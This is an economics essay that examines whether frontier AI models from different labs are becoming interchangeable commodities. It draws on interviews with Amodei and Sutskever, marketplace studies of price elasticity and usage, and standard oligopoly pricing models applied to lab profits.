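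Customers may not let a lab pool what its systems learn on the job. An insurer that has taught a system to spot fraudulent claims won't want the lab to offer the same skill to a competitor. If the insurer keeps that learning on its own computers, the lab's general model doesn't improve and the labs' systems stay as alike as before, but the insurer's copy becomes unlike any system on sale. If most customers agree to share, perhaps in return for a lower price, each lab's model comes to reflect the industries its customers work in.

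A lot of what workers learn would be of little use to anyone else. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and AI labs could easily train a model for it. But someone would have to repeat the training for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and again for the next small task. This sort of learning makes a copy of the AI more valuable to one customer but gives the AI lab almost nothing to pool. To specialize, AI labs need experience that carries over between customers in the same trade.

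The cost of running a system could favour specialists even if one model could hold every skill. If an agent trained only to handle insurance claims cost $2 per claim and a universal model cost $10, an insurer would buy the cheaper one, provided both did the job equally well. But a lab with a universal model could distil a cheap specialist from it for every trade, so lower running costs wouldn't by themselves make labs specialize. A lab would have to keep to a few trades only if it couldn't afford to gather experience in the others.

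Amodei doubts that AI needs continual learning to be very useful. He told Patel that broad training and a long working memory might be enough, since a model can already take in a million tokens, which a person would need days or weeks to read. He said Claude Code's lack of familiarity with their code isn't one of engineers' main complaints about it, because it can read the code each time. Patel replied that programmers have an unusually complete written record of their work, and he doubted that people in many other jobs do.

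If Amodei is right, this kind of learning wouldn't make systems differ more, because a customer could give the same record to any lab's system. He still thought labs had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. Sutskever estimated 5 to 20 years for a system that can learn as well as a person.

### Why AI-run research might lead to equivalent systems

In early 2026, Amodei gave a rough personal estimate that coding models were speeding up AI development by perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The estimate predates the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released later that year.

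If AI systems came to do nearly all of the research, the labs' products might end up equivalent. The argument has five steps:

1. The labs use similar hardware, which they buy from the same few suppliers.
2. They train on similar data, much of it public.
3. AI researchers improve every part of the software, from the training methods to the compilers that translate code for the chips, until there is little left to gain.
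4. Many designs perform about equally well by then, so labs that started with different designs end up with equivalent software.
5. Equivalent software, on similar hardware and data, produces equivalent systems.

This doesn't require a single perfect design, and it allows the process to be slow and very expensive. It also covers specialized models, because any lab with such an AI could have it build them. The one exception is data that only one lab has. ChatGPT's users constantly show OpenAI which replies people like, and the users of coding tools show their makers which code works. A lab could use these records to train a better specialized model, or sell them to its rivals, and any lasting profit would come from the data rather than general intelligence.

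That exception may cover a large part of the market. If systems learned on the job and customers let the labs keep the results, every customer would be a source of private data. Labs could then use equivalent methods and still sell systems with different experience. Sutskever thought the labs' technical approaches would probably converge in the end, but that their systems would specialize through what they learned.

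The premise about hardware is only roughly true, since Google designs many of its own chips. But better chips mostly affect how much computing a lab can afford, so they are more likely to raise a system's overall ability than to change its particular strengths and weaknesses. The premise about data fits pre-training better than post-training, because each lab comes up with its own post-training tasks, as Sutskever pointed out.

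### Equal performance with different profiles

The step from equivalent performance to equivalent systems is the weakest. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research effort to divide between contracts and software, and that a skill's score is ten times the square root of the effort spent on it, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before:

| Effort on contracts and software | Contracts | Software | Average |
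|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 64 and 36 (lab A) | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 36 and 64 (lab B) | 60 | 80 | 70 |

An even split of effort between the two skills gives the best average, but labs A and B each come within a point of that average even though their systems differ by 20 points in both skills. Near the best split, moving effort from one skill to the other barely changes the average. To bring the difference down to 7 or 8 points, both labs would have to come within about a tenth of a point of the best average. AI systems doing the research might manage that if every lab told them to maximize the same average. But a lab that sells mainly to programmers would give them a different target, and better AI researchers would hit that target more exactly.

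AI-run research could also make systems alike because the AIs doing the research at different labs might think alike. Sutskever told Patel that he expected diminishing returns from a million copies of himself, because research benefits from people who think differently. If the labs' models have similar habits of thought, as their shared mistakes and stock metaphors suggest, they may try the same ideas and overlook the same alternatives, so the labs could converge without having found the best design.

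Sutskever also described how competition could counteract this. Agents that compete on a problem and can see one another's work have a reason to try something new, since a rival is already pursuing the obvious approach. A lab could set up such a contest among its own agents. But labs that keep their research secret can't see one another's work, so they might duplicate it without knowing.

### When a lead would matter

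Even if rivals end up with equivalent systems, they could be far apart on the way. Suppose AI-run research first speeds up progress and then runs out of improvements to find, and that lab B follows exactly the same path as lab A one year later:

| Year | Lab A | Lab B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 130 | 110 | 20 |
| 3 | 170 | 130 | 40 |
| 4 | 190 | 170 | 20 |
| 5 | 195 | 190 | 5 |
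| 6 | 195 | 195 | 0 |

B is always one year behind, so the gap equals the progress A made in the past year. It quadruples while research accelerates and disappears only after progress has stopped. A buyer would see a large difference in quality in year 3 and none in year 6. The convergence argument applies to the stage reached in year 6, and nobody knows how long it would take to reach that stage in practice.

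B could also fall further behind if A used its better system to earn money for more computing, or kept its best AI researcher to itself. B could narrow the gap by copying A's methods. Patel asked Amodei why the lab with the best coding model hadn't already pulled away, if these models made research so much faster. Amodei answered that the advantage was growing gradually, and that a speed-up of 5% had been too small to notice among everything else. He added that Anthropic couldn't fully prevent competitors from using its models in their own work. As long as a lab sells its best research tool, its rivals can benefit from the same speed-up.

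### Skills that nobody can score

AI systems doing research can only improve what they can measure. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this would stop a data centre full of them from quickly producing a system that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In Reed's account, isolated AI researchers would keep raising their systems' test scores, but performance outside the lab would not keep up.

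Reed thinks models become good at the tasks they have a chance to practise, and that labs add skills piece by piece. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes each environment as a week's work by an engineer to fix one failure in a leading model. The internet holds a vast record of actual programming work, but only descriptions and advice for most other jobs. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed thinks a method that needs less data wouldn't help much, because the relevant data for most tasks doesn't exist.

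Simulated practice has a similar limitation, since researchers need a way to tell whether the simulation rewards the right thing. Reed says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and software is easier to check than most work. In other fields, the right thing to reward depends on what customers want, which no one knows until customers can buy or refuse a product. Reed argues that continual learning has the same problem, because a lab can't tell which of two learning methods is better without trying both on varied real problems.

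If Reed is right, AI-run research would make the labs' systems alike mainly in skills that a computer can score. In other skills, each lab's system would depend on which customers the lab had and how much data they were willing to share. Reed thinks the best way for a lab to get that data might be to take over industries one at a time and run the businesses itself. One lab might then have years of experience in insurance and another in drug development, which is close to the specialization Sutskever predicted.

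Reed concedes that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and that he may be underestimating how much practice at one task improves performance at others. Amodei expects the improvement to be large. He told Patel that GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow collection of stories, did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web, did much better. He thinks the same thing is happening as labs add more kinds of practice tasks, and he said Anthropic already saw substantial gains in work that computers can't check. Reed discusses this interview, but he considers the analogy weak and says the labs have offered no compelling evidence. The more skills carry over between tasks, the less a lab's particular customers matter and the stronger the convergence argument is.

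### If AI could build AI, what else could it build?

Amodei told Patel that he expected AI models to remain more varied than cloud computing services. Claude and GPT, for instance, are good at different types of programming and have different styles. But he also raised a counterargument, that AI systems able to build AI systems could spread that ability through the economy. He thought this would commoditize the whole economy at once, not just AI models, because if anyone could build anything, no company in any industry would have lasting protection from rivals.

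Patel suggested that the labs would be affected more than other companies because AI research relies unusually heavily on raw intelligence, which AGI would make abundant, and because few technologies spread as fast as new AI methods. Amodei accepted that coding was advancing quickly but said some other parts of AI research were not. He expected the whole economy to move at about the same pace once AI systems were building their successors and everything else.

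Patel's view fits better with what Amodei said elsewhere in the interview. Amodei said a drug invented by AI would still have to go through manufacturing and regulatory approval, and he expected even very capable AI to take time to spread through the economy. A drug company would therefore keep some protection that more intelligence couldn't quickly remove. A training method needs no factory or regulatory approval, so a rival that learns of it can start using it as soon as it has the computers. Those computers would still be scarce and expensive, so AI-run research could make the labs' methods common knowledge well before just anyone could build a leading model.

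## Whether buyers treat models as interchangeable

Models can differ on every benchmark and still be a commodity if buyers take whichever is cheapest. Most of the evidence on buyers' behavior comes from developers and firms that paid for models by the token between 2024 and 2026. Many of them used marketplaces where they could compare hundreds of models and switch with little technical work, so they could treat models as interchangeable more easily than most customers could.

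### The economist's test

Economists judge how interchangeable two products are by what buyers do when the price of one changes. They use two ratios:

own-price elasticity of A = (% change in sales of A) / (% change in the price of A)

cross-price elasticity of B = (% change in sales of B) / (% change in the price of A)

Suppose labs A, B and C each sell 1,000 units a day at the same price, and A raises its price by 10%. If the three systems were a perfect commodity, A would lose all its customers, and B and C would gain 500 units each. A's own-price elasticity would be −100/10 = −10, and the cross-price elasticities would be 50/10 = 5. A 1% rise would have the same effect, giving elasticities of −100 and 50, and both grow without limit in size as the price change gets smaller. If A instead lost 80 units, and B and C gained 30 each, the elasticities for the 10% rise would be −0.8 and 0.3.

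The elasticity of demand for one seller differs from the elasticity for the whole market. People eat about as much bread when wheat gets more expensive, so total demand for wheat barely responds to its price. But a farmer who asks 1% more than the market price sells nothing.

High elasticities are good evidence of a commodity, but low ones are weaker evidence against it. Elasticities can stay low for weeks or months even when the products are identical, because buyers haven't noticed the price change or because switching would cost them more than they would save.

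### Estimates of elasticity

Demand for AI models is hard to measure because better models cost more and also sell more, which makes buyers look as if they don't mind high prices. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Several companies often host the same open-weight model there at different prices, so they compared these hosts to hold model quality constant.

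The study used 32,539 daily observations, each covering one host and one model, and related the logarithm of tokens sold to the logarithm of price. The coefficient on price, which is the elasticity, was −0.55 without adjusting for model quality. It was −1.11 when the study compared hosts of the same model on the same day and removed lasting differences between hosts. A host that raised its price by 10% therefore lost about 11% of its usage.

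The figure of −1.11 is the elasticity between hosts of the same model, not between rival labs' models. These hosts sell the closest thing to a commodity in this market, yet the elasticity is much weaker than a commodity's would be. Differences in the hosts' speed and reliability may explain some of this, but OpenRouter's software also picks the host for many customers, partly by price, which should make usage more sensitive to price. Slow reactions are probably part of the explanation, since the estimate relies on day-to-day changes. If buyers respond this weakly to the price of identical models, a weak response to the price of different ones can't prove that the models' skills matter to them.

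*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, estimates substitution between labs over 27 weeks up to February 2026. Labs hardly ever changed the price of a given model in that time, so Lisk combined 53 models into 20 products, such as one lab's flagship models or its cheap ones, whose average prices moved more. When a product's price rose by 1%, its usage fell by 0.78% on average. A rival product's usage rose by 0.126% if both were open-weight or both closed, and by only 0.008% if one was open and the other closed.

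Few buyers reacted to the price, so these numbers are tiny by the standards of a commodity. But most of those who did react could have moved to a similar product. If a product had five rivals of its own size in its group, they would together gain 0.63% of that size (five times 0.126), out of the 0.78% that it lost.

Lisk's statistical model allowed only for a divide between open and closed models, so it could not find any other. Grouping products by price or by task might have worked as well. The own-price effect also depends on a guess about how much usage takes place outside OpenRouter. Lisk assumed half, which gives −0.78, while assuming a third gives −1.10. Lisk rejects the version that assumes two-thirds because it pushes the measure of how closely products in the same group compete above 1, the maximum the statistical model allows.

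Whether products appear to be substitutes can depend on the choice of statistical model. *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026) compares plain logit, a standard model that requires products to be substitutes, with a model in which buyers pay limited attention. Under logit, a 1% rise in one product's price increased demand for another by an average of 0.001%. Under the alternative, it reduced demand by 0.007%. Lisk's model is related to plain logit but more flexible.

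Another reason to distrust the figure of −0.78 is that a seller facing it could raise its price by 10%, lose less than 8% of its usage, and take in more money while serving fewer requests. Lisk suggests that labs may hold prices down to win users while the market is young. Buyers may also respond more strongly to price than the estimate implies, particularly over a longer period.

### Different models for different tasks

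Buyers choose different models for different kinds of work, which is better evidence than the elasticities that AI is not a single commodity. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in all 12 of OpenRouter's categories of use. In late 2025, Google's models led in just over half of the categories. Programmers preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap coding model.

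Buyers also paid for different levels of ability depending on the task. On the intelligence index that Demirer and colleagues used, the models people chose for programming averaged 0.51 and those they chose for translation averaged 0.32, while the best model available in December 2025 scored just over 0.7. Buyers paid $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine rankings and $0.17 for translation.

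Usage within each category was more concentrated than usage overall. The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. Translation scored close to 8,000, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two sellers. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. People with the same task tend to pick the same model, but which model they pick varies by task.

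But concentration can also arise where buyers see models as interchangeable, because they may all choose the cheapest. Buyers used the least capable models for translation and paid almost the lowest price, so they may have needed only adequate quality and found several models that offered it.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that each lab's models had a distinct mix of uses. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Anthropic usage, while role-play and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek usage. Within a year, science fell from more than half of OpenAI's tokens to under 15%, while programming and technology each rose to 29%.

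Employees of OpenRouter and of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, wrote the study. They conclude that no single model or provider is best for all uses, a conclusion that favors OpenRouter's business. Their data are still useful, but how people use a lab's models may depend on more than the models' skills. For example, programming dominated the use of xAI's models until a free offer in consumer applications brought in other kinds of users. Demirer and colleagues report that xAI also made Grok Code Fast 1 free in a popular coding application.

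Aubakirova and colleagues also measured how long users stay with a model. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month, a far larger share than among those who started later. They compare this to Cinderella's glass slipper: the first model that can do a customer's job fits so well that the customer keeps it. But this explanation relies on a few groups of users picked out after the fact, and about 60% of the users in even these groups had left. They also say that customers build their software around the model that first solved their problem. If so, some may stay because of switching costs rather than because the model is still better for them.

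### What happens when a new model arrives

When a new model is released, changes in the usage of existing models show which ones buyers regard as its closest substitutes. Demirer and colleagues compared usage in the 20 days before and after several launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose. Usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The same thing happened with Claude 4 Sonnet, though many customers kept using its predecessor.

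If models were a commodity and customers cared only about quality and price, a better Claude at the same price should have drawn customers from every lab. Because it did not, Demirer and colleagues conclude that Claude models differ from one another mainly in quality, but differ from other labs' models in kind.

Convenience may explain part of the pattern, because a developer who has written instructions for one Claude model can probably reuse most of them with the next. Twenty days is also a short time to test another lab's model and switch to it.

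Other launches took almost no usage from rivals. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week, but usage of Claude 4 Sonnet, then perhaps the leading coding model, continued on its previous trend. Most of the new usage seems to have been work that nobody had previously paid to use a model for. In a market growing this fast, a cheap new model can succeed without being a substitute for the expensive ones.

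### How many models buyers keep

Fradkin (2025) found that multihoming, or using several models at once, was common among applications on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues, who later replaced that analysis, used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service to study firms. The share of firms using only one model in a month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than half in mid-2025. But most of the firms that used several models still sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them, and Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly experimenting. The Azure figures are weak evidence about switching between labs, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones that Azure offered for most of that time.

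Vercel's AI Gateway is a service that passes requests from applications to the labs. By 2026, most applications with at least a million requests on it used 11 or more models, while the smallest mostly used one, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026).

Buyers may use several models, or multihome, either because the models are interchangeable or because they have different strengths. An insurer might send each claim to whichever of several equivalent systems is cheapest that day. Or it might use one system for contracts, another for software and a third for sorting mail, because each is best at its own job. To tell these cases apart, one would have to know whether the insurer moves the same task to another system when prices change.

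Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that developers were replacing expensive leading models with cheap open-weight ones for easier tasks, and that usage of Chinese models rose sevenfold between March and August 2026. This suggests that models became interchangeable for easier tasks first.

### What consumers prefer

Economists can't infer free chatbot users' preferences from how they respond to prices. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) instead uses votes from LMArena, a website where people ask a question and compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters don't know which lab made each model and have no account or history with either, so their votes reflect only the answers.

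Voters generally preferred models with high benchmark scores, so they largely agreed about quality. They disagreed mainly about style, such as how long, readable or heavily formatted an answer should be. The models differ in style too. OpenAI's have become easier to read over time, while Anthropic's have become more complex. Caoui estimates that more intelligent models account for 71% of consumers' gains in coding between 2024 and 2025, but that better tone, readability and formatting account for 44% or more of the gains in practical advice.

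This suggests that consumers see differences between models that are matters of taste rather than quality, and that benchmarks miss. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5 because many users preferred the older model's manner. Such differences are consistent with the finding that different models answer open questions with the same ideas, since two models can both call time a river and still differ in length and tone.

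### How much more buyers pay for Claude

Open models processed more than half of the text on Vercel's platform in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to an AFP report carried by TechCentral.ie that October. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of business customers' spending on the platform.

If both figures cover August, buyers paid at least 1.9 times as much per token for Claude as for everything else. Anthropic's models aren't open, so they handled at most half of the text. If they handled exactly half and received 66% of the spending, the other half received 34%, which makes the price ratio 0.66/0.34, or about 1.9. If they handled less than half, the ratio was higher.

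Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) gives figures for July that allow a direct calculation, and Vercel's edition of a month earlier does the same for June:

| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Anthropic's share of tokens | Anthropic's share of spending | Price of a Claude token relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | 32% | 61% | 3.3 |
| July | not given | 30% | 65% | 4.4 |
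| August | over 50% | under 50% | nearly two-thirds | at least 1.9 |

"The rest" includes both closed rivals and very cheap open models. In June, open models handled 29% of tokens for less than 4% of the spending, which leaves about 39% of tokens and 35% of spending for closed models from labs other than Anthropic. A Claude token cost about 2.1 times as much as a token from those closed models, compared with 3.3 times as much as a token from the rest as a whole.

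Many buyers were clearly willing to pay more for a Claude token than for another lab's token, although they could have switched within the same service, so tokens are not all one commodity. But buyers want finished work, and the data don't show what a finished task costs. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while Claude costs $1.90 and succeeds 95% of the time. If a firm can check the results at no cost and try again, each success costs $2 on average with either model. Claude's higher price would then reflect its higher quality, as with a better grade of coal.

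The higher price may also reflect different work. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so a model used mostly to write will look more expensive than one used mostly to read. Firms may also save Claude for difficult jobs. Vercel reports that the price per token is far higher for back-office work and recruiting than for coding, and suggests that buyers pay more where a wrong answer would be expensive. That can't be the whole explanation, since legal users on OpenRouter paid only $0.16 per million input tokens in late 2025, less than translators paid.

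Open models' share of tokens more than quadrupled between April and August, but Anthropic's share of spending stayed between 61% and about 66%. Customers therefore seem to have used cheap models more for new or easy work, or work previously done by other labs' models, than for the work that earned Anthropic its money. A few heavy users may also account for much of the change. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open models reached 62% of Vercel's tokens on 22 August, but only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers were running one in June.

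The rise of open models weakens one argument from 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, yet had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December. They inferred that closed models had advantages that benchmarks missed. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), an anonymous compilation of OpenRouter's figures, puts the open share at 60% by mid-June. If that is right, many buyers were slow to switch to open models rather than opposed to them.

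### Why falling prices don't settle the question

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. According to the AFP report, the investment research company Morningstar found that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. Demirer and colleagues report a thousandfold fall in two years for models as good as GPT-4. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives a 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026.

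The average price customers pay per token has fallen much less, because they keep moving to better models. On OpenRouter, the average price of an input token stayed near $1 per million throughout 2025, while the model processing the typical token became more capable. On Vercel, the average price per token rose by almost 20% in May 2026, stayed flat in June and fell by 13.6% in July, ending slightly above its April level.

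The cost of a finished task can also fall more slowly than the price of a token, because newer models often reason at length before they answer. If a model's tokens cost 97% less but it uses ten times as many, the task costs only 70% less. For an agent that works for hours and rereads its own notes, the number of tokens may matter more than the price of each.

Even a large fall in the price of a task wouldn't prove that models had become commodities, because cheaper production also lowers prices. If a lab with no rivals always charged twice its running costs, and those costs fell from $10 to 30 cents per million tokens, its price would fall by 97%, from $20 to 60 cents.

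Technology and competition have both lowered prices. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026), the journal version of the study, identifies three causes, according to the extracts in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*: better designs and training need less computing for the same ability, better hardware and software make each model cheaper to run, and competition pushes prices down. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* argues that competition replaced technology as the main cause in May 2024. Its evidence is a statistical test that finds a change in the price trend at that date, but such a test can't show what caused the change.

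A better sign of commoditisation would be sellers charging the same price for models of the same grade. But in December 2025, at almost any level of measured intelligence, some models on OpenRouter cost up to a hundred times as much as others. Labs also seldom responded to one another on price. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in only 0.9% of weeks and open models, whose hosts compete to sell the same models, in 10.5%, whereas wheat prices change every day.

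More signs of price competition appeared in 2026. According to the AFP report on TechCentral.ie, OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% two months later. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", though companies are expected to list any serious risk there.

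Buyers also have more sellers to choose from. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) finds that the number of developers whose models offer the best performance available at their price rose from two to eight in three years. These developers' models may still differ in quality, since each may be the best choice at a different price.

### Where Anthropic's revenue comes from

Anthropic said in its prospectus that more than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. This seems to suggest that customers quickly abandon a model once it is no longer the best, and that a lab has to keep improving its models to keep its customers.

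Rapid growth alone could produce most of that figure. According to the AFP report, Anthropic's revenue grew 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third, so revenue of 100 in the first quarter would have become 245 and then 355. If every first-quarter customer had kept using the same model and spending the same amount, old models would have brought in only 100 of the 355, or 28%, and new models would have earned the other 72% without any customer switching.

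Other data suggest that existing customers do switch models. Willison (2026) quotes July figures from Ramp, which provides payment cards to 70,000 businesses. The ten Claude models listed account for 63% of spending on Anthropic's models, and the three from 2025 for just 3%. Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July, already had 3.5% of the month's spending. But customers didn't all choose the most capable model, Claude Fable 5. It had 8%, against 28% for Claude Opus 4.8, and Willison thinks its cost put buyers off.

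These figures are consistent with vertical differentiation between Anthropic's own models. Anthropic has often released a new version at the price of the old one, as it did with Claude 4 Sonnet, and almost any customer will take a better product for the same money. The figures are weak evidence about horizontal differentiation between labs, because a customer who would never leave Anthropic and one who compares every lab's models each month would both move from an old Claude to a new one.

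Telling these customers apart requires seeing what they do when another lab has the better model. OpenRouter's 2025 figures show this only partly. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% early in the year. Google then took the lead after releasing Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and xAI gained a large share from August. But total usage was growing fast, so a lab could lose share without losing customers, as Anthropic seems to have done when Grok Code Fast 1 arrived.

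## What interchangeable models would do to the labs' profits

Between 2024 and 2026, buyers used different labs' models for different work and paid more for some than for others. How much a lab could earn from a human-level system depends on why buyers prefer it to a rival's, and on how much computing power the labs have for serving them. Economists have a standard pricing model for each situation. In the examples here, every lab has a marginal cost of $1 per task, on top of what it spent on training.

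### Four prices for the same task

Suppose an insurer would pay up to $10 to have a claim checked, and two labs sell identical systems that cost $1 per claim to run. If one lab charges $3, the other can charge $2.90 and take all the customers. The first then has a reason to charge $2.80, and so on until the price reaches $1. This is Bertrand competition, and economists call the result a paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit. The insurer keeps $9 of the value of each task, while the labs cover their running costs but recover none of what they spent on training.

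Now suppose every buyer values a task at $10 if the best system does it and at $8 if the next best does. The follower can't charge less than $1, and at that price a buyer comes out $7 ahead. The leader can therefore charge up to $3, which also leaves the buyer $7 ahead. Its $2 margin equals the difference in value between the two systems. If the systems were worth $100 and $98 a task, the leader still couldn't charge more than $3. But a lab that got far ahead through AI-run research, with a system worth $100 a task against the follower's $8, could charge up to $93.

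For horizontal differences, the usual model is the one Harold Hotelling published in 1929. Buyers are spread evenly along a line with a seller at each end. One end might stand for firms that mainly need contracts read, and the other for firms that mainly need software written. A buyer at one end who uses the other end's system loses t dollars of value per task because of the poor fit, and buyers in between lose proportionally less. If labs A and B charge prices p(A) and p(B), A's share of the buyers is

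1/2 + (p(B) − p(A)) / 2t

When both labs charge their marginal cost plus t, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. If marginal cost is $1 and t is $2, that price is $3. Each lab then earns $2 per task on half the market, an average of $1.00 across all buyers. If A raised its price to $3.20, it would earn $2.20 per task on 45% of the market. If it cut its price to $2.80, it would earn $1.80 per task on 55%. Either way, its average would fall to $0.99.

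Sellers can also make a profit on identical products if they compete on quantity. In the model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each seller decides how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where buyers take the total. Suppose there are three equal labs, and total demand has an elasticity of 1.5, so it rises 1.5% when the price falls 1%. If one lab supplies 1% more, total supply rises by a third of a percent, and the price has to fall by about 0.22%. The lab gets the lower price on everything it sells, so its extra tasks add 22% less to its revenue than their price. It stops expanding when that smaller amount equals its marginal cost, which gives

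(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / (number of sellers × elasticity) = 1 / (3 × 1.5) = 22%

With a marginal cost of $1, the price is $1.29. Ten sellers would have a margin of only 7% and a price of $1.07.

| Model | Systems | Price | Margin, as a share of price | Who earns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand | Identical | $1.00 | 0% | Nobody |
| Vertical differences | One is better for everyone | Up to $3.00 | Up to 67% | The leader |
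| Hotelling | Each suits different buyers | $3.00 | 67% | Both sellers |
| Cournot | Identical, limited supply | $1.29 | 22% | All three sellers |

### Why it matters that labs book computers early

Price competition can lead to Cournot's result if sellers build capacity before they compete on price, as the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*. Their model helps explain how the result could apply to AI, even though labs post prices and a rival with an identical system could undercut $1.29.

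Suppose buyers want 1,000 tasks a day at $1.29, and each of three labs has booked just enough computers to handle a third of them. A lab that cut its price would attract more requests than it could answer and earn less on the ones it did answer, so no lab undercuts the others. At $1.00 buyers would want about 1,460 tasks, but no lab books computers for the extra 460 because selling them would lower the price of everything it sells. This result requires that labs can't add capacity at short notice, and it also depends on which customers the cheaper lab serves before it runs out.

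AI labs come close to meeting the first requirement. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Anthropic usually books most of its computing power 12 to 18 months in advance.

Booking computers ahead keeps the price from falling only if the labs have forecast demand correctly. Suppose 80 cents of the $1 pays for computers under contracts that the labs can't cancel, and 20 cents pays for things like electricity that they need only when they do the task. If buyers turn out to want half as many tasks as expected at every price, the price has to fall to 81 cents before all the computers are busy. The labs then lose 19 cents on every task, but they keep selling because each task brings in 81 cents and turning it down would save only 20.

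### Amodei's model of the industry

Amodei cited Cournot's model of competition when Patel asked him in February 2026 how AI labs would ever make a profit. With three firms each acting rationally, he said, competition doesn't push margins to zero. He expected AI to have three or perhaps four sellers, like cloud computing, because entering the business is so expensive. He added that someone with $100 billion to spend would also need rare expertise, and that their entry would reduce the profits that had attracted them.

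As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose buyers spend $450 billion a year on identical systems, demand has an elasticity of 1.5, and each lab has to spend $30 billion a year on training to keep up. Three labs would each sell $150 billion worth and have $33 billion left after running costs, a margin of 22% and enough to pay for the training. With a fourth lab, the margin would fall to 17% and each lab's sales to $112.5 billion, if total spending stayed the same. That would leave each with only $19 billion, so a fourth lab would stay out. But the training costs that keep out the fourth lab would also use up most of the $33 billion each of the other three has left, reducing its profit to about $3 billion, or 2% of its sales.

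Amodei's own illustration describes a much more profitable hypothetical lab. It pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other half goes into training, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. The margin over the cost of serving customers is 67%, three times what the Cournot formula gave above. With three sellers, the formula gives 67% only if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, meaning that halving the price would increase use by only about 40%. Use of AI has grown far more than that as prices fell, though better models also contributed.

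Most of the margin Amodei forecasts would therefore have to come from differences between the models. He does expect models to differ more than cloud services do, but then his forecast depends on whether AI becomes a commodity, even though the appeal to Cournot seems to make that question unimportant.

Amodei explained the labs' losses at the time with another set of stylized figures. A model that cost $1 billion to train last year brings in $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns a profit of $2 billion over its life. But the lab also spends $10 billion this year training the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year even though each model is profitable.

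Amodei expected these losses to end when spending on training levelled off. The industry's computing power was growing about threefold a year, while he thought AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, so training costs couldn't keep growing at the same rate indefinitely. If the lab's training budget stayed at $10 billion, and a model that cost ten times as much to train earned ten times as much, the lab would take in $40 billion, spend $10 billion on serving customers and $10 billion on training, and make a profit of $20 billion.

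Profits in any one year would also depend on how well the lab had forecast demand. The lab with $100 billion of computing takes in $3 of revenue for every dollar of computing it uses to serve customers. If customers need only $30 billion of computing, the lab takes in $90 billion and loses $10 billion, but has $70 billion of computing left for research. If they need $70 billion, it makes a profit of $110 billion but has only $30 billion of computing left for research. In Amodei's view, a lab's profit therefore mainly shows whether it bought too little computing or too much.

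Amodei has an interest in this argument. He co-founded and runs Anthropic, which sold shares to the public nine months after the interview, and lasting margins make an industry worth more to investors. He did say that the figures were illustrations, not Anthropic's own.

### If progress slows

Patel objected that a lab makes money because its model is better than the alternatives. If the lab stopped training new models, he said, its profit margin might disappear after two months. Amodei's economic model would then require progress to continue forever, because rivals would catch up once the best systems stopped improving. Amodei disagreed, and pointed again to industries that have stayed profitable with few sellers.

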